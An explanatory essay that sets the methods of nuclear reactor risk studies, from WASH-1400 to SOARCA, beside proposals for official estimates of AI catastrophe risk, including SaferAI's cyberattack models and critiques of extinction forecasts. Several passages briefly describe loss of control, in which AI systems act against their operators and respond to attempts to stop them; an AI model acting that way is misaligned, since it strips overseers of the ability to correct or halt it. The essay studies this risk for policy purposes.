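# What commissioned reactor risk studies imply for government estimates of AI catastrophe risk

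## How reactor risk studies work and what AI institutes do

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method of estimating the risk of rare and severe accidents. Analysts list the sequences of events that could lead to an accident, estimate the probability and consequences of each, and combine the results. US nuclear regulators commissioned the first full-scale PRA, the reactor study known as WASH-1400 (1975), and now use the method routinely. Several governments now run bodies that test advanced AI systems, and people who study AI risk disagree about whether one of these bodies should try to quantify the risk of AI catastrophe. The reactor studies are relevant because they began in a similar position, with the government wanting a probability for a kind of accident that no large civilian reactor had yet had.

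An AI catastrophe is harm on the scale of mass death or the lasting loss of services that a whole country depends on. People could cause one by using AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to attack infrastructure such as power grids. AI systems could also cause one if they act against their operators' intentions and the operators can no longer stop them. The term does not cover other harms, such as biased decisions, fraud and job losses.

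### Risk as three questions

The definition of risk that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) works with goes back to two consultants. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, described a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences are if it does. The answer takes the form of a table. Each row holds a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and a measure *x* of the damage, and the risk is the whole list of rows:

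R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten this to "risk is probability times consequence", as many people do. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 10,000 people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one person both come to 0.01 expected deaths, yet hardly anyone would treat them alike. Kaplan and Garrick preferred to sort the rows by severity and add up the probabilities from the worst row upwards, which gives, for every level of damage, the chance of that much damage or more. The resulting graph is called a risk curve, and they thought the best-known examples were probably those in WASH-1400. Because the analyst is also unsure of the probabilities, they asked for a family of curves rather than just one. A study's overall estimate is a single total, which leaves out most of this information.

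Kaplan and Garrick also distinguished frequency from probability, which people often treat as the same thing. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, such as the number of power cuts a year at a plant. A probability is a degree of belief on a shared scale. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. An event that has never happened can therefore have a probability without an observed frequency, and Kaplan and Garrick thought probabilities were needed precisely when data were scarce. Reactor studies contain both kinds of number, but a study of AI catastrophe would have to rely much more on degrees of belief.

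### One accident, from power cut to total

NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* describes three levels of a reactor PRA. Level 1 covers damage to the reactor core, Level 2 covers the escape of radioactivity, and Level 3 covers harm to people and land. A loss of outside power shows how the levels connect.

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, and the plant needs electricity, normally from the grid, to cool the core. Losing grid power is the initiating event, and from it the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches at each safeguard that may work or fail. The first branch is whether the plant's emergency diesel generators take over. If they fail, the plant is in a station blackout. The next branch is whether the plant can keep the core cool with batteries and pumps that run on steam or diesel until somebody restores power. If it can't, the fuel overheats and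 the sequence ends in core damage.

Numbers for this sequence come from NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants*, for which analysts at Idaho National Laboratory modelled all 103 US power reactors in 2005. They put the loss of outside power at 0.036 per year of reactor operation, or about once in 28 years. The emergency power system then fails with a probability of 0.0015, and the coping measures with a probability of 0.055. Multiplying along the branches gives

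0.036 × 0.0015 × 0.055 ≈ 0.000003

or three core damage accidents per million years of reactor operation. The last factor needs some care. Nobody measured 0.055. The analysts calculated the frequency of core damage from detailed models of each plant and then divided by the other two figures, so the 0.055 stands for everything in those models that happens after the generators fail. The short multiplication is a fair way to read the result, but the work lies underneath it.

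Much of that work goes into fault trees. A fault tree starts from one failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. The NRC's *Introduction to Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a training manual, explains the idea with an alarm clock that does not ring at sunrise. The buzzer may have no power, may have received no signal to sound, or may be broken. The analyst breaks each of these down further until reaching events for which failure data exist or can be developed. For a diesel generator, such events include failing to start, failing to keep running, and being out of service for maintenance when it is needed.

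Plants have backup generators because two are less likely to fail together than one is to fail alone. If each of two generators fails one time in a hundred, independently of the other, both fail together one time in ten thousand. That calculation doesn't hold when one cause disables both. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history of the study published by the NRC, gives the example of two pumps that fail because of the same bad maintenance. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a fault tree has to include it as a separate item. The Idaho analysts did so, and they also tested how much the generators mattered by doubling their failure rates. The blackout figure nearly tripled, from 3.0 to 8.2 per million years, because some of the combinations in the tree need two or more generators to fail independently, so they grow with the square of the rate or faster.

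The analysts derived the generator failure rates mainly from tests. They compared these rates with how generators performed when they were actually needed between 1997 and 2003. The failure rate in actual use was towards the high end of the range they had derived, at about the 86th percentile, but it was based on only six failures, too few to tell whether generators did worse in use than in tests.

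To finish Level 1, the analyst repeats the exercise for every other initiating event and adds up the frequencies of the sequences that end in core damage to get the core damage frequency. For the average US plant in 2005, this was 17 per million years of operation, with station blackout accounting for 18 per cent. If that average held throughout, 103 running reactors would have roughly one core damage accident every 570 years. The total leaves out fires, floods and earthquakes at the plant, as well as accidents while a reactor is shut down. It also doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. For station blackout alone, the 5th percentile was about 9 per billion years and the 95th was 11 per million, a difference of more than a thousandfold, though part of that spread reflects real differences between plants.

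At Level 2, the analyst takes the core damage sequences and works out what happens inside the containment building, such as whether tubes in the steam generator rupture or whether the debris of the core can still be cooled. The result is the amount, type and frequency of radioactive releases. At Level 3, the analyst adds wind, rain, the number of people living nearby and how fast they can leave, to estimate injuries, cancers and contaminated land. The third of Kaplan and Garrick's questions is answered only at this level. Many studies stop before Level 3, and the Idaho figures come from Level 1.

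### The studies that regulators commissioned

For a long time, reactor designers picked a set of "credible" accidents, such as a large pipe break, and built the plant to survive them, without using probabilities. In 1953 the statistics director of General Electric, which ran the government's plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington state, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster from the chance of each small mishap leading to it. According to Bartel, the company realised eight months later that it could not obtain realistic probabilities. Its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure, the data came in the wrong form, and the statisticians knew too little about reactors and the engineers too little about statistics. The company kept studying how components and systems fail, hoping to combine the results into a full model, but in 1964 its staff admitted that they had not succeeded.

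The first large public study, WASH-740, estimated consequences but gave no real probabilities. Brookhaven National Laboratory published it in 1957 at the request of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which was preparing a law on nuclear liability. Wellock (2021) reports in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Brookhaven's worst case was 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. To estimate the likelihood, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency then in charge, polled experts and arrived at about one in a million per reactor-year, while conceding that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Some of the experts refused to give an estimate.

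An update in the mid-1960s did no better. One contractor, working from a short operating record, could show only that a major accident was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. A second method, which combined judgement with failure data, gave estimates from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹⁶ a year, which differ by a factor of a hundred million. The AEC's regulatory staff considered these estimates useless.

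WASH-1400 was the AEC's next attempt. It began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC's own staff ran it from day to day. The study took more than 50 people and several million dollars, and its new method combined event trees and fault trees in one calculation. The accepted probability of a meltdown had been one in a million, and Rasmussen himself had given the commissioners a rough estimate of that order in 1973. The draft of August 1974 surprised the study's sponsors by putting the overall probability at one in 17,000, nearly 60 times higher, although it also found that most accidents would do less harm than people feared. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that designers had planned for.

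The AEC, which began the study, both promoted and regulated nuclear power, so it had an interest in reassuring the public. Congress saw a conflict between the two duties and abolished the agency under the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, before the final version of the study was published. The NRC, whose only job was safety, took over the regulation of reactors in 1975 and issued the final version, WASH-1400, that October. An outside panel criticised the study in 1978, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant, the type of accident whose importance Rasmussen's team had pointed out.

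The NRC continued to commission studies. NUREG-1150, published in 1990, covered five plants, because the earlier work had covered only two and American reactors differ so much in design and operation that results for one do not apply in detail to another. The State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) project, which ran from 2007 to 2012 (NRC, *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)*), reexamined the two WASH-1400 plants with modern computer models. Bixler, Gauntt and colleagues analyzed one of them, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, at Sandia National Laboratories (*State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project Volume 1*, 2013). The NRC and Sandia have since completed three further studies of the uncertainty in such results (Wagner, *An Overview of the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Uncertainty Assessment Accident Progression Insights*).

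| Study | Sponsor | Performing body | Scope | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WASH-740 (1957) | AEC, at the request of Congress | Brookhaven National Laboratory | Worst-case accident at a large reactor | 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in damage; probability from a poll of experts only |
| WASH-1400 (draft 1974, final 1975) | AEC, then NRC | Rasmussen's team of contractors and AEC staff | Two reactors, Surry and Peach Bottom, standing for the US fleet | First full PRA; one in 17,000 per reactor-year in the draft; risk curves |
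| NUREG-1150 (1990) | NRC | NRC staff with Sandia and other contractors | Five plants, including Surry and Peach Bottom | Separate risk estimates for each plant |
| SOARCA (2007–2012) | NRC | Sandia, with NRC staff | Selected severe accidents at Surry and Peach Bottom | Slower accidents and smaller releases than in earlier studies; almost no immediate deaths |

Unlike the two studies above it in the table, SOARCA examined selected accidents in great detail and did not add up a plant's total risk, so its reassuring findings cover only "the analyzed accidents".

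### The government AI bodies

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems. Britain opened the first in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and examines what models can do in fields such as biology, chemistry and cyberattack, and how well their safeguards hold. Developers give it access to their models by agreement, often before release. The institute has no power to license or stop a model. It publishes test results, research and software that others can use to run similar tests.

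Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It also relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Its mandate includes testing for capabilities that threaten national security and developing guidelines and standards for industry. It has also published evaluations of Chinese models.

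The European Union's AI Office is closer to a regulator. It is part of the European Commission and oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include the routes to catastrophe described above. From August 2026, the Act allows the Commission to enforce these rules by demanding documents, obtaining access to models to evaluate them, and imposing fines. The Office's publications are mostly guidance, including a code of practice on how developers can meet their duties.

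None of these mandates calls for an overall estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The institutes mainly measure single components under test conditions, which is closer to measuring the failure rate of the diesel generators. Suppose a test finds that a model greatly improves a novice's success at some step in making a pathogen, an improvement called uplift. To estimate the risk from that result, an analyst would need an AI risk model, which sets out the steps from the capability to the harm and gives a quantity for each. It would have to include how many people try in a given year, how many get past the model's safeguards, how many then obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, and how many people die if they succeed. The Idaho analysts could take the first number in their chain from records of power losses at American plants. No such record exists for attempts to build a biological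 weapon with the help of AI, and people who make such attempts have good reason to hide them.

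## The case for an official estimate of AI catastrophe risk

Supporters of an official estimate accept that the records are limited but want governments to try anyway. They argue that decisions about AI already depend on probabilities, whether or not anyone writes them down. If officials allow the release of a model that could help people make weapons, they have in effect judged a catastrophe unlikely enough to accept. Publishing an estimate would let other people check that judgement.

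### Judgements that nobody writes down

Several AI companies have published capability levels at which they promise stronger safeguards. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the levels that companies had chosen for cyberattacks. Many were defined by words such as "meaningful", "material" and "significant", with models treated as risky above the level and safe below it. Two people could agree that a model gives attackers "meaningful" help while one expects an extra serious attack every decade and the other expects ten a year. A few companies had been more exact. Magic, a small developer, set its level at a tenfold cut in what an attack costs the attacker. OpenAI once proposed a doubling of the attacker's productivity but later dropped the figure.

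Leaving out likelihood can also make rules too strict. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explains that a dangerous capability may do little harm if malicious people cannot get hold of the model, or if society has improved its defences.

The AEC did the same when it left the worst reactor accidents, known as Class 9, out of its environmental impact statements because it judged their probability to be about one in a hundred million. Wellock reports that the Environmental Protection Agency wanted more than judgement behind that claim. At a meeting in March 1973, the AEC heard that if it was telling the world these accidents were incredible, it ought to explain why.

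Once a number is on paper, people can attack it. In 1969 a consultant to the AEC's safety advisers, E. P. Epler, looked at upsets that require a reactor to shut down quickly, such as a loss of feedwater. A plant typically had one a year, and he estimated that the shutdown system failed about once in a thousand demands. If the country built 1,000 reactors, it could expect

1,000 reactors × 1 upset a year × 1/1,000 = 1 failed shutdown a year

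General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion. Stephen Hanauer, a technical adviser at the AEC, called this nonsense, and experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Epler had allowed for common-cause failures, such as a defect that had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor. The numbers didn't settle the issue, which remained unresolved for another 15 years, but they showed how far apart the two sides were, which the phrase "very unlikely" would have hidden.

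*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about AI. A prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks is consistent with almost any outcome. If an analyst instead predicts a tenfold increase and losses stay flat, something in the model is wrong and a reviewer can look for the error.

### Trying before knowing how

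Hanauer was wary of probabilities. Before WASH-1400, he had written that analysts could not yet be sure they had considered every way a reactor might fail, and that they lacked adequate failure data. In March 1972 he met Norman Rasmussen, whom the AEC wanted to lead the study, and found his plan persuasive. He still asked himself, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Rasmussen warned him that the result would lack precision, and Hanauer accepted that the team might have to "learn by trying".

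Hanauer wanted to try estimating the probabilities first because he thought the alternative was worse. The AEC could have estimated only the consequences of an accident, but it had done that in WASH-740, and critics of nuclear power had been quoting the result ever since. He was ready to fall back on a consequence study if estimating the probabilities proved impossible.

Rasmussen's own change of view shows most clearly what was learned from the attempt. In May 1973 he won over the commissioners with an estimate of one in a million, based on the chance that a reactor vessel would fail. Wellock calls this estimate more judgement than method, because Rasmussen had done little work on fault trees by then. Fifteen months later, with the fault trees in place, his team's draft gave one in 17,000. The two figures don't cover exactly the same accidents, since the first counted only meltdowns that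 seriously harmed people's health, but Wellock still considers the first estimate far off.

The draft corrected both sides of the public argument. An industry body had said that a major meltdown "would not be permitted to occur". If the odds are one in 17,000 per reactor per year, 1,000 reactors would have an accident every 17 years, rather than every thousand years at odds of one in a million. Opponents relied on WASH-740 and its unpublished update, whose worst case was perhaps 45,000 deaths. Rasmussen's team found that most accidents would do far less harm than that.

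Later studies changed the figures but did not reverse either correction. The 2005 average for US plants is lower than Rasmussen's figure but still 17 times the old estimate of one in a million, even though it excludes fires, floods and earthquakes. SOARCA's results on severity support the same correction as Rasmussen's, at least for the accidents it examined.

This is good evidence that quantifying risk disciplines judgement, because the sponsors wanted reassurance about likelihood and did not get it. But Rasmussen's team could use a growing record of component failures in its fault trees. An AI study would have to use expert opinion in place of much of that data, so it would be less likely to surprise its sponsors.

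Other fields have taken the same path as reactor regulation. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They credit risk modelling with part of the safety gains in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They also found that all five sectors combine probabilities with fixed requirements that apply however unlikely the event, such as the rule that a reactor must survive a large pipe break. AI developers can seldom give guarantees of that kind, because they don't understand how their models work inside. Touzet and colleagues therefore want research into provably safe AI systems alongside risk modelling. Their survey supports an official estimate as one part of regulation, but gives no example of a sector that relies on estimates alone.

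### Broad coverage in rough bands

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate this risk. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment rebuilt PRA for general-purpose models. Their proposal comes closest to the coverage of a full reactor study. They chose breadth over precision because they think "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

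The assessor starts with four categories:

- capabilities, meaning what the system can do;
- domain knowledge, such as knowledge of pathogens or of software flaws;
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act;
- impact domains, meaning the individuals, the society or the natural world that could suffer.

Each category divides, level by level, into single hazards. The hazards at the lowest level are only examples, and the assessor has to add those that fit the system being assessed. For example, an assessor might take phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money, from an existing catalogue of cyberattack techniques. The assessor would then add an entry under "knowledge of psychology" for AI-written phishing messages that exploit information the system has about the victim.

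To find hazards missing from a catalogue, the assessor takes one item at a time, imagines it at the highest level the system could plausibly reach while everything else stays fixed, and asks what harm becomes possible. The assessor also looks separately at harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something useful. The two can combine, as when a system plans skilfully but doesn't understand the side effects of its plan.

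Next the assessor traces a pathway from each hazard to the people it would hurt, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. Each pathway then gets a level of severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a level of likelihood. Murray and Barrett's team quote the formula that Wisakanto and colleagues suggest for likelihood:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm follows, if someone misuses it)

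Analysts give their answers in bands that span orders of magnitude, because Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be inappropriate without failure statistics to support them. This makes the result imprecise. If an analyst can place each of the three factors only within a tenfold band, their product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range.

At every step the assessor writes down the evidence, the assumptions and the sources of doubt, and a workbook combines the results into a report card. This record may be more useful to a public body than the bands, because someone who thinks the estimated risk of misuse is too low can find the line where the assessor set it and see why.

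### Nine cyberattack scenarios

A group centred on the research organisation SaferAI has gone further and produced numerical estimates. So far it has tested its general method most extensively on cyberattacks, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Murray and Barrett's team, which set out the method, thinks it should also work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems, but doesn't claim that it works for diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

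The group defined each scenario by an attacker, a target and a method of attack. The nine scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to espionage by the most capable states, and include ransomware attacks on small and large firms and sabotage of small and large infrastructure sites. For each one, the analysts calculate

expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack

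Because the factors multiply, modest increases in each can produce a much larger loss. If AI raised all four by half, the loss would be about five times as large (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1).

To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, the group models it as a chain of steps, like a path through an event tree. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 categories, such as gaining initial access and moving through the victim's network. Each step either works or fails, and the attack succeeds only if all of them work. The experts estimate the chance that each step works assuming the previous one did, which accounts for some of the dependence between steps.

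The analysts first estimated baselines for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help. They used incident data, police and industry reports, and case studies, and had one specialist review each baseline.

They then used two sets of 40 tasks to link AI test results to changes in risk. Cybench consists of hacking competition puzzles, and BountyBench of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and chose five from each set. For each chosen task, an expert estimates the chance that a given step of the attack succeeds if an AI system can solve every task up to that one.

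This is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting and combining probability judgements where data are lacking. The group approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The one scenario they covered, ransomware against small firms, required 50 estimates from each specialist. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop and estimated again.

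The other eight scenarios would have taken too much of the specialists' time, so the group asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts. One human specialist checked its figures for implausible values.

In the last step, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. Repeating this many times produces a spread of possible losses, which shows both the experts' average estimate and how unsure they are.

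With AI at the level of the best systems in October 2025, expected losses were above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was largest for phishing by amateurs. With AI able to solve every task in both sets, expected losses were significantly higher still. AI raised losses in some scenarios by bringing in more attackers, and in others by making attacks more likely to succeed or more damaging.

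In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts' written reasons were partly that AI tools of the time would get in the way of skilled attackers. The other cause was a quirk of the arithmetic. For quantities such as a ransom payment, the group calculated the average as

average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

where *m* is the best guess and *a* and *b* are the ends of the fitted range. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and a range from 1 to 100. The average is 23.5. If a simulated expert then gives a best guess of 12 with a range from 8 to 16, the average drops to 12, although the best guess has gone up. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow in just this way.

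Murray and colleagues compared human and simulated experts on the ransomware scenario that both had estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower, and the human estimates of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. But one human expert ignored the baseline and gave a figure three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

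The group advises against using the exact numbers for decisions, and the comparison supports that advice. The models assume that attackers have full access to the AI and face no new defences, which raises the estimates, while the simulated experts' caution lowers them.

The study is more persuasive as an example of learning by trying, because the group found out which data it lacked. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, so the failure rate of each step is hard to establish. The analysts also had no suitable test of an AI system's ability to deceive people and had to extrapolate from hacking tasks. As a result, the largest increase they estimated, in phishing, was based on the least relevant tests. The method also uses expert estimates of average damage and does not model rare, extreme losses separately, which Murray and colleagues recommend changing. This gap matters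 most for an estimate of catastrophe, because those extreme losses are what it is meant to measure.

Other researchers have come closer to estimating the risk of catastrophe, though with hypothetical test results. Halstead and Righetti asked how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI enabled an extra 10 per cent of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza.

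### A network that analysts can update

Jackson and colleagues want a model that can change as evidence arrives, and they consider the fault tree too static for that. They propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is a variable, such as the quality of AI-written emails, and each arrow shows that one variable affects another. Each node has several possible states. If arrows lead into a node, a table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states in the nodes that directly affect it.

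Their example is phishing. They cite an experiment in which 54 per cent of recipients clicked on a link in a message from an automated AI system, about as many as for human experts, against 12 per cent for ordinary phishing. Suppose analysts think there is an even chance that a new model can write messages of the better kind. The chance that a recipient clicks is then

0.5 × 0.54 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.33

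If a test raises their confidence in the model's ability to 0.9, the chance of a click rises to about 0.50. The calculation also works in reverse. With the original even chance, if a recipient clicks, the probability that the message was of the better kind is 0.27 / 0.33, or about 0.82. A real network would have many more nodes, including defences such as email filters, but would work the same way. SaferAI's cyber models are simplified Bayesian networks that don't support this kind of backward reasoning between attack steps.

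Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues would treat an expert's opinion as equivalent to a number of observations, using a larger number when the expert is more confident. Real observations would gradually outweigh the opinion as they accumulated. Analysts could also vary one node at a time to see which capability or defence changes the result most.

The purpose is to set thresholds. Once somebody has decided how much risk is tolerable, analysts can use the network to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes the same use of risk models.

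Jackson and colleagues have not calculated a threshold. Their phishing network is an illustration, and they say that nobody has a standard method for turning test results into probabilities. SaferAI asks experts to estimate the probabilities, and its results show how much those estimates can differ. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether a finished network would have predicted new incidents.

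### Can anyone list the ways AI could fail?

The nature of AI raises an objection to all three methods. PRA needs failure modes that analysts can specify in advance. Engineers can do this for a reactor because they designed its parts and know what each one is for. But developers train an AI model on data and cannot divide the result into parts with known failure rates. A general-purpose model also has no fixed set of uses, and a capable one might get round a safeguard in a way nobody had thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues take the objection seriously and compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

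They reply that a complete list is impossible, but a structured search is still better than revisiting the same few familiar dangers. The four categories make an assessor look in places they would otherwise ignore. The assessor also describes how the system could lead to the harm, which doesn't require a diagram of the model's internals.

This reply mostly succeeds for misuse. SaferAI's group divides the attack into steps and treats the AI model as a single unit. However the model works internally, a criminal who uses it to hold a firm's data to ransom still has to get into the firm's network and reach the data. Analysts can list those steps in advance and ask how much easier AI makes each one.

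The reply is weaker for attacks that have never happened, such as Murray and colleagues' example of amateurs sabotaging a uranium processing plant. The baseline number of such attacks is zero, so there is nothing to multiply, and the analyst has to invent an absolute figure. Murray and colleagues say wholly new kinds of attack would need a different approach.

The case for an official estimate is weakest for loss of control, where the AI system itself takes the steps that lead to catastrophe. Those steps depend on what the system is trying to do and how it responds to attempts to stop it. A structured search can produce plausible scenarios for developers and institutes to test, but it gives no grounds for saying that those scenarios account for most of the risk. Hanauer had a similar doubt about reactors, and WASH-1400 proved useful despite its gaps. However, the small leaks and human errors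 it revealed were failures of machinery and procedures that people already understood. A public body could therefore defend an estimate for a named misuse scenario much more easily than a total for all AI catastrophes.

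## The case against a probability, and the case for ranking without a total

Opponents of an official estimate of AI catastrophe risk think a bad number is worse than none. Others would keep the method of the reactor studies but drop the total probability, using event trees and fault trees only to find which weaknesses matter most. Both positions go back to the early decades of reactor regulation.

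### Refusing to give a number

When the AEC asked experts to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster for WASH-740, some refused. Bartel reports that they believed nobody could calculate it and that giving a figure would lend credence to the idea that somebody could. A cautious estimate with a wide margin would not have satisfied them, because readers would still have assumed that the AEC had some idea of the answer.

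Hanauer's doubts before WASH-1400 were less absolute. He questioned whether models of severe accidents would match real failures, but he wrote only that such techniques did "not yet" give the AEC adequate assurance. That left him free to change his mind in 1972.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, make an argument like Hanauer's about AI. They examined forecasts of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and they object to governments acting on them. They don't object to such forecasts as research, or in principle to giving a unique event a probability. They think a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that does not rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on the open release of AI models, which would mainly burden the people and companies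 that benefit from open models.

A car insurer can justify an estimate with past accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different group might change the estimate by 20 per cent, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is relevant to the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

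Asteroid scientists can justify an estimate with a theory. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government. A reader who commented on the essay added that the asteroid estimate has a clear baseline, which is the risk if nobody tries to deflect anything. AI companies already work on controlling their systems because customers want products that do as they are told, so it is hard to say what "no action" would mean for AI.

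Without past cases or a theory, forecasters rely on judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among "superforecasters", people with training and a strong record in prediction, the median was 0.38 per cent.

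Trusting whoever has the best record fails for rare events, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. Two forecasters both know the true probability of everything. One always reports it, while the other does the same but never goes below 1 per cent, so a one-in-a-million risk is reported as ten thousand times too high. How many forecasts would it take to tell from their scores which forecaster is better?

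Call the second forecaster's floor ε, here 0.01. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only a fraction ε of events fall below the floor, and each costs the second forecaster very little. Under the logarithmic score, a common way of marking forecasts, the average gap between the two is of the order of ε². Luck makes the scores vary, with a variance of about 0.1. To see the gap through the luck, the number of forecasts *N* must be large enough that

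√(0.1 / N) is much smaller than ε²

so *N* is of the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, another common rule, it is of the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion. No forecaster will ever have a record that long.

The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so unsure forecasters have a reason to give higher probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that recruitment also raises estimates, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to go into AI research.

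Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that officials can use the numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high to be called optimistic. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

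### Replies to the refusal

Hickman, a product manager at the prediction site Metaculus, defends probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that stated probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress well, and that they complement scenario planning. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this, since they favour forecasts of AI milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects. But a good record of predicting milestones doesn't validate a probability of extinction, for the reason they give in their thought experiment.

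Another reader of the essay made a stronger objection, that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase the risk, but if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they can be confident of that. A policy that suits a range of estimates also has to work if the high ones are right. They answer that whoever wants to limit freedom bears the burden of proof. That is a political principle, and someone who gives more weight to preventing disasters can reject it without disputing their claims about forecasts.

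A third reply, about what forecasters are asked to judge, comes from the panel that reviewed WASH-1400, seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis who included both critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, defended the use of opinion where data ran out. They compared it to betting on horses, where the final odds are purely opinion but closely match the results over the long run. They also noted that Rasmussen's team had used opinion, often from engineers who knew the type of event, only for single steps in an accident and never for the overall probability of a meltdown.

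The forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave opinions on the total, so their disagreement is weak evidence against a study such as SaferAI's, which asks for opinions on single steps. However, Lewis and colleagues made an exception for events nobody has experienced, such as a reactor's pressure vessel bursting, and wanted extra caution wherever a result depended on one. Bettors do well because they see the results of thousands of races, but nobody has seen people lose control of a superintelligent system. The reply therefore holds for estimates for cyberattacks but does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main case.

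### Whether reactor methods suit AI

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, objects to the method itself. Fault trees come from hardware engineering, which deals mostly with random failures, such as pumps wearing out at a rate engineers can measure by watching many similar pumps. Software doesn't wear out. If two parts of a program can change the same value at the wrong moment, the error is in the design and remains until somebody changes it. Engineers call such failures systematic. For critical software, they apply stricter development methods the more dangerous a failure would be, rather than trying to measure a random failure rate.

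Khlaaf doesn't think those methods apply to AI either, because the designer of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns. She concludes that nobody can quantify new kinds of AI failure the way engineers do for control systems.

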